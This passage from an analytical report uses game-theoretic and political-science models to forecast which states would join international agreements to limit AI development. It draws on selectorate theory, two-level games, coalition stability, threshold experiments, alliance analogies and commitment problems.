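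That leader could still sign if she found 30 to compensate her 20 supporters. She might draw it from her own reserve if she valued the agreement that highly, or other governments might provide it, for instance by lifting export controls on chips for companies that her supporters own. Her participation constraint is therefore that her personal gain from the agreement plus any foreign contribution must be at least 30. A leader with a small coalition is more likely to refuse at first, but foreign governments then have fewer people to satisfy.

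By contrast, the leader with 100 supporters could lose office if she refuses to join, because a challenger who promised to join could offer each of her supporters 0.5 more than they get now. This risk makes her outside option worse than the status quo.

The example leaves out free riding by assuming that the safety benefit depends on this country joining. It also assumes that the rents are spread evenly. If 5 of the 100 supporters hold all the rents, those 5 lose 9 each while the other 95 gain 1 each. The leader then has to compensate or replace those 5. Every supporter has equal weight in the model, so replacing 5 is easy if other people are willing to join the coalition. Replacing a major donor or the head of the country's largest AI company could be much harder.

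To quantify the constraint, a forecaster would need to know what the leader's own supporters would give up for a limit on AI. A national poll in which most people favour regulation doesn't measure that, because many respondents may vote for the other party and many of the leader's voters may not care enough to switch. Lobbying budgets give some evidence of what a limit would cost companies, since a company has little reason to spend $10 million fighting a rule that would cost it less than that. But they give only a minimum, and companies also lobby over the details of rules they can accept.

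### How time in office discounts the benefits

An AI agreement would impose most of its burdens soon after it took effect, while its main benefit, avoiding a disaster, might come years later. A leader who cares only about what happens while she is in office will weight that benefit by her chance of still being in office when it comes. If she has a 20 percent chance of losing office each year, her chance of still being there in five years is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.33. A leader with a 5 percent chance of losing office each year has a 0.77 chance of lasting that long, so she gives a benefit five years away more than twice as much weight.

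Democratic leaders tend to have larger coalitions, which favours joining, but also shorter careers, which favours staying out. The table combines the two effects for an agreement whose costs fall immediately and whose safety benefit of 1 arrives after five years.

| Total rents lost | Supporters | Yearly chance of losing office | Discounted benefit | Cost per supporter | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
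| 50 | 100 | 20% | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| 50 | 20 | 5% | 0.77 | 2.50 | −1.73 |
| 25 | 100 | 20% | 0.33 | 0.25 | +0.08 |
| 25 | 20 | 5% | 0.77 | 1.25 | −0.48 |
| 42 | 100 | 20% | 0.33 | 0.42 | −0.09 |
| 42 | 60 | 5% | 0.77 | 0.70 | +0.07 |

Both leaders refuse when the agreement destroys 50 in rents. If it destroys 25, the leader with the large coalition joins and the other still refuses. In the last pair, the secure leader has 60 supporters instead of 20, and she joins while the democratic leader refuses. Forecasting which country will join therefore requires knowing the size of the rents, the size of each coalition and how secure each leader is, not only which country is a democracy and which is an autocracy.

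A leader's job security should also affect the decision less if the government expects dangerous AI soon. If the benefit would arrive after two years instead of five, the weights would be 0.64 and 0.90, which are closer together.

This way of discounting probably exaggerates the problem for some leaders. A leader's supporters will usually still be alive after she leaves office, so they may value future safety and reward her when she signs. She may also care about her reputation after she retires. But because she risks losing office each year, she may open negotiations that someone else has to finish.

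### Negotiating abroad and at home

Even a leader who wants an agreement may be unable to get it approved at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators from different countries try to reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator needs domestic approval for it. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would win this approval, and a deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

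On the scale from the five-state example, 0 is no limit on AI training and 100 is a verified halt. If the people who have to approve a treaty in state A would accept anything up to 45, and those in state C would accept anything from 30 upward, any agreement between 30 and 45 could pass in both countries. If A's maximum falls to 35, a deal is still possible, but it will be closer to what A wants. If it falls to 25, the two ranges no longer overlap, so no deal is possible.

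A small win-set can therefore strengthen a negotiator's bargaining position, so long as it doesn't prevent agreement. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, so if all 100 vote, approval depends on the 67th most favourable senator. A forecaster who used the median senator's position, as in Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining models under majority rule, would overestimate the treaty's chances.

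A president can usually endorse a principle without asking the Senate, which is one reason to give endorsement a higher probability than ratification. A leader may sincerely make a promise and then fail to get it approved at home, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing imports, but Congress refused to approve the change. Other governments can find it hard to tell such a failure from deliberate cheating, and a leader who has changed her mind may prefer to blame her legislature.

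Ratification in Putnam's sense covers any domestic decision needed to endorse an agreement or carry it out, so it doesn't require a parliament. For example, Japan's armed forces had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. If a government agreed to inspections of its data centres and its defence ministry then refused to admit the inspectors, ratification in this sense would have failed, even if the agreement had been formally ratified. Closed governments also have win-sets, but outsiders can't estimate them by counting votes.

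Domestic divisions can also make an agreement possible. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national income, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth and the United States promised to end its controls on domestic oil prices. Putnam argues that a faction within each government already wanted the policy it promised but couldn't get it adopted without foreign pressure. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant to the end. American officials sometimes asked foreign negotiators to press them harder on oil imports.

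A forecaster who had read only Schmidt's public statements would have misjudged which side he was on. Forecasters could make the same mistake about AI if officials who want limits on training are waiting for a foreign government to demand them. A leader's public opposition is still evidence that she will refuse to join, but it is weaker evidence when part of her government would welcome the agreement.

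Leaders can also change their own win-sets. According to a familiar argument, hawkish presidents find it easier to make peace with an enemy, as Richard Nixon did with China, because the public trusts them not to concede too much. *The Ratification Premium*, which combines formal theory with historical cases, accepts the core of that argument but finds that dovish presidents can get around this disadvantage, for example by making deals with other members of the elite. Even if a count of senators' current positions showed too few votes for an AI treaty, a president might therefore still get it ratified by offering the last few senators something they wanted.

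### Why re-election can favour a weak treaty

So far the leader has only had to accept or refuse fixed terms, but leaders also help write treaties. Battaglini and Harstad (2020) argue in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* that leaders who face re-election may deliberately write treaties that a later government might break.

Their model has a green party, which minds the cost of complying with an environmental treaty less than the median voter does, and a brown party, which minds it more. None of them would want to bear this cost without a treaty. Suppose compliance costs the green party 2, the median voter 3 and the brown party 4. The governing party first negotiates with a foreign country over the sanction its own country will face if it doesn't comply. An election follows, and the winner decides whether to comply or accept the sanction.

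If the sanction is above 4, either party would comply, and the treaty is strong. If it is below 2, neither would, and the treaty is ineffective. Between 2 and 4, the green party would comply but the brown party would not, and the treaty is weak.

The median voter has no reason to prefer either party under a strong treaty, because both would comply, or under an ineffective one. Under a weak treaty the election matters, and the party in power can set the sanction to its own advantage. A green government sets it at 4. The voter then expects to lose 3 under the green party, which would comply, and 4 under the brown party, which would accept the sanction, so she leans green. If a brown government is in power, it sets the sanction at 2. The voter would rather accept that than lose 3 by complying, so she leans brown.

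In both cases the party in power is worth 1 more to the median voter than its rival. If each unit adds 10 percentage points to the government's chance of re-election, that chance rises from 50 percent in an even race to 60 percent. The foreign government agrees because the two sides can compensate each other in the negotiations.

A weak treaty is never the best choice for the foreign country and the median voter. They would do best with a strong treaty if the benefits exceeded the costs, and with no treaty otherwise. But if holding office is valuable enough, both parties sign a weak treaty in either case. A dictator whose survival doesn't depend on the treaty would sign a strong one or none. Competitive elections may therefore make signing more likely and later compliance less certain.

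The 2016 working version adds that these treaties tend to be too ambitious. Because the government knows that its successor may not comply, it promises larger cuts than it would if it weren't facing an election. A treaty can therefore promise deep cuts and still change little. Technology can separate the political parties too, so the argument doesn't depend on sanctions. If clean technology would make compliance cheap for both parties, a government may invest too little in it to preserve the difference between them. By analogy, a government might withhold funding for chips that would make an AI limit cheap to verify.

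Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI. The first is that the foreign country will certainly impose the agreed sanction. In practice, it might also aim the sanction at the leader who broke the promise instead of the whole country. The second is that everyone at home would prefer not to comply if there were no treaty. If the median voter wanted limits on AI anyway, she would prefer the green party under any weak treaty. A brown government might then gain from a strong treaty, which would force both parties to comply and take the issue out of the election.

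Battaglini and Harstad tested their predictions on environmental treaties signed over 40 years by a large panel of countries, and they call the supporting evidence preliminary. They also note that arms control and trade agreements usually have more specific enforcement rules than environmental ones. An AI treaty modelled on arms control agreements might therefore be stronger than their results suggest.

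### The dispute over the evidence

Selectorate theory is useful for forecasting only if coalition size affects what governments do. The 2003 book tested this by comparing countries. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, reviewed the book and judged that its statistical work held up well overall, despite some problems in defining the variables.

*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) found a serious statistical error in the book *The Logic of Political Survival*. Large coalitions and democracy usually go together, so it is hard to tell which of them is responsible when such countries have, say, longer life expectancy. The usual method is to put both in the same regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. The book instead replaced democracy with only the part of it that coalition size and selectorate size could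 not predict. This attributed to coalition size any effect it shared with democracy. Clarke and Stone proved that the estimate for coalition size was exactly what it would have been if democracy had been left out.

They then repeated the book's main tests with the error corrected. Of 70 estimated effects, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The error had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. For example, the book had found that living under the largest type of coalition instead of the smallest added almost 13.5 years to life expectancy, more than four times the corrected estimate. It had also found that larger coalitions were associated with higher government spending, but after the correction they were associated with lower spending.

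Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), accepting the criticism of their method but not the conclusion drawn from it. They ran new tests without the faulty step, controlling for the elements of democracy that aren't part of coalition size. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

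The reply supports the claim that coalition size is associated with the goods governments provide, at least on its own measure of coalition size. Clarke and Stone had also tried a different measure of W/S, and only 2 of 29 results supported the theory, while 10 contradicted it and 17 were inconclusive. The outcomes they re-examined range from measles immunisation to corruption and war, but don't include joining treaties. The evidence is therefore a reason to include coalition size in a forecast about AI agreements, but it doesn't show how much weight coalition size should get.

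The original measure of coalition size also has only five possible values. That may be enough to separate broad types of government, but not to determine how many people a particular leader has to satisfy. Some critics doubt that formal rules determine the winning coalition in authoritarian states. In China, for example, the coalition might be the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the two dozen or so in the Politburo or the roughly 200 full members of the Central Committee. If joining gave each supporter a safety benefit of 1 but cost the coalition 50 in rents, split equally, each supporter would lose about 6 in the first case and about 1 in the second, but gain 0.75 in the third.

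## When does a shared threat bring enough states together?

Even when every leader would gain from an agreement, each may be tempted to free ride. Economists developed coalition models, mostly for pollution treaties, to work out how many states will join anyway. No world government can force a country into such a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning every member prefers to keep it.

### Why stable coalitions tend to be small

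Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, and Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, studied which pollution treaties would be stable, meaning that no member would want to leave and no outsider would want to join. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing treaties can do little. Carraro and Siniscalco found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.

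Suppose there are ten identical states, and each state that restrains itself loses 5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. No state will restrain itself alone, because it would lose 5 to gain 2. The members of a coalition, however, decide together and count the benefits they give one another. Two members would each lose 5 to gain 4, so restraint is worthwhile only for a coalition of at least three, whose members would each gain 6 or more.

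| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (they don't restrain themselves) | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | – |

Suppose three states have joined. If one leaves, the other two are better off abandoning restraint, which cuts the leaver's payoff from 1 to 0, so each member stays. A fourth state would get 3 by joining but gets 6 by staying out, because the other three continue their restraint without it. A coalition of four would lose a member for the same reason, so only a coalition of three is stable. If all ten states joined, each would get 15, but any one of them could then get 18 by leaving.

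Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, derives a general rule for such problems. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit to each state. Here that ratio is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, so the stable number is 3. If each state's restraint gave every state only 0.55, the ratio would be 9.1 and all ten would join. Each would then gain just 0.5, for a total of 5, compared with 150 under full membership in the first example. Barrett concludes that states can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

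To hold the coalition together, the members might threaten to abandon restraint if anyone leaves. But if the tenth state left and the other nine carried out this threat, each of the nine would give up 13. They would be tempted to forgive the leaver and continue their restraint, and a state that foresees this will not take the threat seriously. Barrett therefore counts only threats that the remaining members would still want to carry out as a group.

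Not all economists accept this restriction. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts the thesis that only small coalitions are stable with the more optimistic thesis that a coalition of all countries can be stable. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces the optimistic result to the assumption that the whole agreement collapses when one country leaves. In the ten-state example, a leaver would then get 0 instead of 15 and would stay. Past climate treaties fit Barrett's assumption better, since the Kyoto Protocol survived Canada's departure and the Paris Agreement survived that of the United States.

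The number of members also stays small when states can choose how much to do. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, presents a version of Barrett's model in which ten countries decide how far to cut pollution. Members cut more as their number grows, which rewards joining. But only three countries sign, because a fourth would earn 5,600 inside the treaty and 6,200 outside it. The treaty raises the countries' total payoff from 38,000 to 57,200. That gain is about 12 percent of what full cooperation would add.

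All these states are identical, which is a poor description of frontier AI. Suppose instead that two of the ten states do nearly all the dangerous work. If either one stops, it loses 5 and every state, including itself, gains 4. Neither will stop alone, but if both stop, each gains 8 and loses 5. If one then left the agreement, the other would resume, so both stay. The other eight states sign nothing and get almost the whole benefit. A stable coalition of two would be a failure in most pollution problems, but it might be most of what an AI agreement needs, at least until other countries catch up.

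### When the danger is a catastrophe

In the first example, each state's restraint makes the world a little safer, but some dangers arrive suddenly. A fishery may survive heavy fishing up to some point and then collapse, and people who fear a loss of control over AI usually have a sudden disaster in mind.

Suppose each of the ten states will lose 30 in a catastrophe unless at least eight restrain themselves, and ignore any smaller benefits. A state still gives up 5 by restraining itself. If seven states have joined, an eighth will join because it gives up 5 to avoid losing 30. A ninth would give up 5 for nothing, and so would a single state that joined when no others had. The stable outcomes are therefore that eight states join or that none do.

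All ten states prefer the first outcome, so the main task is to assure each of the eight that the other seven will join. The ten may still disagree over which two get to stay out. Barrett (2012), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that treaties are well suited to giving such assurance. If governments know where the threshold lies and the loss from crossing it is much greater than the cost of avoiding it, the danger itself gives them enough reason to comply.

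Barrett illustrates this with an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, in which six players each had €40 and had to put a total of €120 into a common fund. If they fell short, each had a 90 percent chance of losing any money they had left. Only five of ten groups succeeded, but the players were not allowed to talk. Barrett calculates what would happen if the six had a treaty requiring each to pay €20. If one withdrew, the other five would pay only €84 in total, leaving the sixth to pay the missing €36 or face the likely loss. Either way, that player would expect to end up with €4 instead of €20, and so would not withdraw.

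The size of each state's loss matters. If each of the ten states would lose only 4.5 in the catastrophe, their total loss of 45 would still exceed the 40 that eight states would pay to prevent it. But each of the eight would be paying 5 to avoid losing 4.5, and none would do so without help from the others. Governments also refuse to pay if they doubt enough that the danger is real. A government that thinks the catastrophe has a one in ten chance of ever occurring expects to lose 3, so it refuses to pay 5 even if it knows that eight states are needed.

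Cooperation suffers most when states are uncertain how many of them must restrain themselves to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe is certain if too few of ten states restrain themselves, and each state would then lose 30. The required number is equally likely to be any from one to ten. Each state that joins raises the chance of safety by one-tenth, which cuts its own expected loss by 3. Joining costs 5, so no state joins if each decides for itself, even though one state's restraint would cut the ten states' combined expected losses by 30.

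This example is the same as the first, but with a benefit of 3 instead of 2. A treaty whose members decide together could keep two states as members, since 5 ÷ 3 is 1.7, which rounds up to 2. But two states would be enough to prevent the catastrophe only one time in five.

Full membership can survive a little uncertainty about the required number of states. If that number is equally likely to be six, seven, eight, nine or ten, the tenth state to join cuts its expected loss by a fifth of 30, or 6, which is more than 5, so full membership holds. If the number is equally likely to be anything from four to ten, joining cuts the tenth state's expected loss by only about 4.3, and full membership breaks down.

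### What happened when people played the game

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested these predictions on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Each student also had a separate €20, and lost €15 from their total if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

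If all ten students bought 15 chips each, they each went home with €32.50. If nobody bought any, they each went home with €16. A student who bought nothing while the others bought 15 each would cause the loss and end up with €22.75, so students had no reason to cheat as long as they could trust the others.

Ten groups played this version and eight avoided the loss. In each of the two failures, one student gave much less than they had pledged. Ten other groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided it. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. All 20 groups that faced this uncertainty suffered the loss, whether or not they knew how large it would be. Sixteen bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four reduced its probability only to between 80 and 93 percent.

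The collapse occurred because buyers lost money on expensive chips, even though the group gained. Within the uncertain range, each additional expensive chip cost €1 and cut the probability of the loss by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer. Including the €0.05 that every chip paid, the buyer got back €0.20, while the group as a whole got back €2.

When the threshold was uncertain, the students proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average instead of about 150, but then bought fewer than 80. Their answers to a questionnaire suggest that they used proposals to get others to contribute. A forecaster who treated ambitious declarations as a sign of coming restraint would have wrongly expected these groups to contribute more than the groups that knew the threshold.

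A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), varied the width of the range. Its theory predicted that groups could cooperate if the range was narrower than about 16 chips and would fail if it was wider.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
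| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break occurs where the theory predicts, but six of the ten groups in the second row left some chance of failure, although the theory allows all ten to succeed. The two papers probably share the 20 groups in the top and bottom rows, because the results in those rows match those of the 2012 experiment so closely. The papers should therefore not count as independent confirmations.

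Governments may learn more about a danger as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether learning more partway through helps. They had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six, and most groups began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $108 and $132. This increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. A vaguer warning, with a range of $84 to $156, did not have this effect.

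These results are mostly discouraging for AI. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it, or how much restraint would prevent that. If the experiments are a guide, an alarming incident would help only if governments could learn from it fairly precisely where the danger begins. The finding that uncertainty about the loss is harmless also applies poorly to AI, because the students knew they would lose at least €10, while governments disagree about whether there would be any catastrophe at all.

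However, the experiments involved ten equal players, none of whom could do much alone. Where two states do most of the dangerous work, each knows that its own restraint matters a lot. The players were also students deciding how to spend €11, with no voters or generals to satisfy. Governments have both, which could make them worse at cooperating than the students, although having months to negotiate and real penalties available could make them better.

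### What makes coalitions larger

Treaty drafters can make the first example more like the catastrophe by adding a minimum-participation clause, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until a given number of states have ratified it. If all ten had to ratify, each state would compare 15 with 0 and join. But credibility is again a problem, because if nine ratified and the tenth refused, the nine could waive the clause and get 13 each instead of 0, and the tenth would get 18. In Barrett's 1998 model, members would want to waive any clause except one set at three, the number of states that would have joined anyway.

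Barrett notes that most treaties have more members than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly help states to coordinate. This should work well in the catastrophe example, where a clause set at eight guarantees that no state gives up 5 for nothing. But a demanding clause also gives each required state a veto, as in the nuclear test ban, which cannot take effect until all 44 listed states ratify it.

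Members can also pay outsiders to join. In the ten-state example, a fourth state loses 3 by joining the first three, while each of those three gains 2. The three could jointly pay it 3 and still be better off. They could also recruit all seven outsiders at 3 each, which would leave each of the three with 8 instead of 1, and each recruit with 18.

The arrangement breaks down if the original three are free to leave. Once the fourth has joined and the original three have paid their shares, each of the three gets 2, but any one of them could get 6 by leaving. Carraro and Siniscalco therefore found that payments can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, only with some form of commitment. Carraro later judged in *Beyond Kyoto* that a climate agreement signed by all countries was unlikely even with payments, and that the most one could expect was several regional agreements.

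A penalty on outsiders can encourage states to join just as a payment can, but members don't pay for it, at least not openly. Suppose every member restricts trade with every outsider, and each member's restrictions lower an outsider's payoff by 0.5. Staying out of the original agreement is worth 3, the cost of 5 that a state avoids minus the benefit of 2 that it loses. With three members, the penalty is only 1.5, so nobody else joins. With seven, it is 3.5, so the remaining three states want to join and the coalition grows to ten. Below seven, the coalition shrinks back to three. The treaty's designers therefore need to bring in at least seven states, and a minimum-participation clause set at seven would help.

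In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus applied this idea to global warming with a model of the world economy. Members of his proposed club would adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside it. He found that without penalties, the only stable coalitions did very little, but quite small tariffs could sustain a large coalition that cut emissions deeply.

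The best-known real case is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, and nearly every country joined. Barrett and Dannenberg credit these restrictions with enforcing it, but Barrett's 1998 paper explains that the problem was unusually easy because banning ozone-depleting chemicals was worth so much compared with its cost. Every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had followed. The trade restrictions were needed to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty, and poorer countries received payments to join. Rich countries would still need to be persuaded to support an AI treaty.

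The order in which states join may matter too. Grabisch and colleagues model four countries that enter or leave an agreement one at a time. Pollution harms three of them and leaves the fourth unaffected. If countries can leave without penalty, the process always ends with two of the harmed countries in the agreement and the other two outside. If leaving carries a large enough penalty, such as damage to a country's reputation, all four can stay in the agreement, but only if the unharmed country joined first.

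This happens because the unharmed country never gains by joining an existing agreement. If it is a member from the start, each harmed country that joins leads the unharmed country to cut its emissions further, which makes joining worthwhile. Once two harmed countries have formed an agreement without it, a third would rather stay out and benefit from their cuts.

A government that doubts the dangers of AI is in much the same position as the unharmed country. The result suggests that supporters of an agreement should try to involve such a government from the start instead of inviting it to sign a finished text. Its reason for agreeing is less clear. In the model, the unharmed country begins the process only because every country's payoff counts as zero until one of them makes the first move, and even then it begins only 19 percent of the time. It also needs compensation from the others to end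 up no worse off than it would be alone.

The number of members can also be a misleading guide to what an agreement achieves. Grabisch and colleagues cite Pavlova and de Zeeuw, who found that large coalitions of unequal countries can be stable, but only when many of the members contribute little. An AI treaty signed by a hundred countries with no frontier developers could do little to slow frontier development.

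### Predicting who sides with whom

States facing a threat from another state have to decide which side to join as well as how much to contribute. *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (Axelrod and Bennett, 1993) tries to predict which side each country will join, using the size of each country and a score for how well each pair gets along. Its model searches for a division into two camps that keeps friends together and enemies apart as far as possible, giving more weight to larger countries.

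Suppose states A, B and C have sizes of 3, 2 and 1 and dislike one another equally. Putting two of them in the same camp creates strain equal to the product of their sizes. The strain is 6 if A and B are together, 3 if A and C are, and 2 if B and C are. Because A is the largest, the model predicts that B and C will unite against it despite their rivalry.

Axelrod and Bennett applied the model to 17 European countries before the Second World War. They measured each country's size with an index of its population, industry and military strength in 1936. They scored each pair of countries on ethnic conflict, religion, border disputes, type of government and recent wars, and weighted the five factors equally. Of the 65,536 possible ways to divide the countries, only two were stable, meaning that no single country could reduce the strain by switching sides. The better of the two put Britain, France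 and the Soviet Union on one side and Germany and Italy on the other. Its two errors were placing Poland and Portugal on the German side.

Getting 15 out of 17 countries right from such crude data is impressive, although the two researchers chose their factors knowing how the war had turned out. The model is harder to use for an AI agreement because it puts every country in one of two camps, so it can't represent a state that stays out. It also assumes that threats come from particular countries. If the danger is a technology that any country might build, there is no single country for the others to unite against.

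### Is an AI halt like a wartime alliance?

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that the comparison with wartime alliances still holds. The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which was also behind Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement to halt AI development until someone can build superintelligence safely. People often ask the team why rival states would accept such a sacrifice, and it answers that they will set their rivalry aside if the threat is grave enough.

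The essay lists seven coalitions as evidence, including the Greek city-states that fought Persia, the Western powers and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Churchill had opposed communism all his life but embraced the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it.

MIRI prefers this analogy to the usual one with nuclear non-proliferation because non-proliferation lets the existing powers keep their weapons, while the halt would bind the leading powers too. MIRI also thinks deterrence would not be enough, because some companies and governments would race for superintelligence whatever the risk, so a coalition would have to make building it impossible. States have spent heavily on such aims before. The Second World War cost the United States over 40 percent of its annual income at the war's peak, and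 MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

The analogy supports a forecast only if governments believe in the threat. MIRI describes a world in which either Washington or Beijing is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. A forecast of agreement depends largely on that assumption, because almost any of the models would predict some kind of agreement once both governments held those beliefs. MIRI expects the threat to become clearer with time, but the threshold experiments suggest that a clearer sense of danger is not enough if governments remain unsure where the threshold lies.

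The wartime allies faced a threat they could see, in the form of armies. Britain and France negotiated with the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939 for an alliance against Germany. The talks failed, and in August the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany. It allied with Britain only after Germany invaded it in June 1941. If a government will believe that AI is dangerous only after an equivalent attack, an agreement may come too late to help.

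The threat also has to come from outside the coalition. The Allies gained nothing by strengthening Hitler's army, and a member that stopped fighting risked conquest. With AI, the coalition's own members are most likely to create the danger, and a government that thinks it could control superintelligence may see leaving as a way to win. MIRI acknowledges this problem and suggests thinking of an advanced AI system as a hostile foreign country inside a data centre. That comparison fits a system that has already escaped control, but an agreement to halt has to work earlier, while the system is still a project that some members are proud of.

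Finally, the coalition must be able to defeat the threat. The allies could disband once Germany surrendered, but a halt works only by prevention, so it must hold for as long as anyone could start again. MIRI says a halt might have to last decades, while none of its seven examples lasted more than about ten years. It also notes that coalitions tend to last only as long as the threat does. A successful halt could make the danger seem remote and weaken members' reasons for staying.

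All seven examples are coalitions that formed. They show that bitter rivals can unite, which some sceptics about China and the United States seem to doubt, but not how often rivals do. To estimate that, someone would have to count the cases in which rivals faced a common threat and failed to unite, as in the talks of 1939. Two such failures alongside the seven successes would give a base rate of 78 percent, while 20 would give 26 percent. Nobody appears to have made this count, and the result would depend heavily on what qualifies as a common threat.

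In the most recent example, Iran fought the Islamic State at the same time as the United States, but in a parallel campaign outside the American-led coalition. It is unclear whether such parallel action should count as a coalition. Two governments that fear the same AI system might likewise each restrain their own companies without signing anything. That could be good for safety, but a forecast that they would join an agreement would still be wrong.

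### Starting with the middle powers

A different plan from 2025 does not depend on either superpower cooperating at first. Middle powers, which have economic weight but cannot compete in a race for superintelligence, would form a coalition against that race. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, they would impose sanctions, then embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right to use force in self-defence.

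The plan relies more on penalties than on fear of a common enemy, so it depends less on whether the superpowers believe in the danger. A government that dismissed the danger might still join to keep its trade. The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20 percent of the world's economy and 20 percent of its population, which protects early members from confronting a superpower alone. Each new member would then increase the penalty for staying out, as in the ten-state example with penalties. But 20 percent may not be past the tipping point. In that example, the tipping point is seven states out of ten, and a coalition that starts to impose penalties too early shrinks.

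Middle powers would give up little by not building superintelligence, since few of them could. They would give up more by imposing the embargo, which would reduce their trade and invite retaliation, so each would be tempted to leave it to the others. The plan tries to limit this temptation by having all members escalate together when someone crosses an agreed line, so that retaliation falls on all of them. But a member would still have to prefer carrying out the threat to quietly exempting its largest customer.

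The penalties must also exceed what the target expects to gain by staying out. The coalition's supporters concede that even total isolation might not stop a superpower that expected to reach superintelligence soon and then dominate everyone else. The coalition would therefore have the most leverage early on, when governments have the least evidence of danger.

Some middle powers do have leverage out of proportion to their size. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, gives the example of ASML, which makes the Dutch lithography machines. She wants small groups of countries to pool such advantages so that no superpower can coerce them. Her coalitions would help their members develop AI, not stop others from developing it. A country could easily join one of these coalitions but refuse to join one that embargoes the United States.

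Liu also describes how leverage can weaken over time. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. A superpower facing a chip embargo would have strong reason to do the same, so a penalty large enough to change its decision this year might be too small in five years.

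## Why would a state believe that its rivals will keep the agreement?

A government may prefer an AI agreement to a race and still refuse to join, because it expects a rival to cheat or to demand better terms once that rival is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides would prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

### Why a fast shift in power can defeat a good deal

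The idea comes from research on war. War is destructive, so there should always be some settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states sometimes fight anyway. Two of his answers are that states hide how strong and determined they are, and that no authority above governments can make them keep their promises. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that several kinds of this commitment problem share a common mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power from one side to the other.

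Suppose a leading state and a rising state share a benefit worth 1 a year for eleven years. A war would destroy a fifth of the benefit and give the winner the rest. The leading state would win a war today with probability 0.7, so war is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 11 = 6.16 to the leading state and 0.3 × 0.8 × 11 = 2.64 to the rising state. If they split the benefit 60 to 40 every year, the leading state would get 6.6 and the rising state 4.4, so both prefer the split to war.

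Now suppose that from the second year onward the rising state would win a war with probability 0.8. War would then be worth 0.64 a year to it, and it would reject any deal that gave it less. The leader could get at most the whole benefit this year and 0.36 in each of the next ten years, a total of 4.6. That is less than the 6.16 it expects from attacking now, so it attacks. The rising state would be willing to promise to keep to the 60–40 split, but nothing would make it keep that promise a year later.

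If the same shift took ten years, at five percentage points a year, the leader could get up to 8.1 from peace and would not attack. By the time the rising state became strong, few years of benefit would be left to fight over. The leader would also not attack if the shift were sudden but small. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 0.4, the leader could get up to 7.8 from peace.

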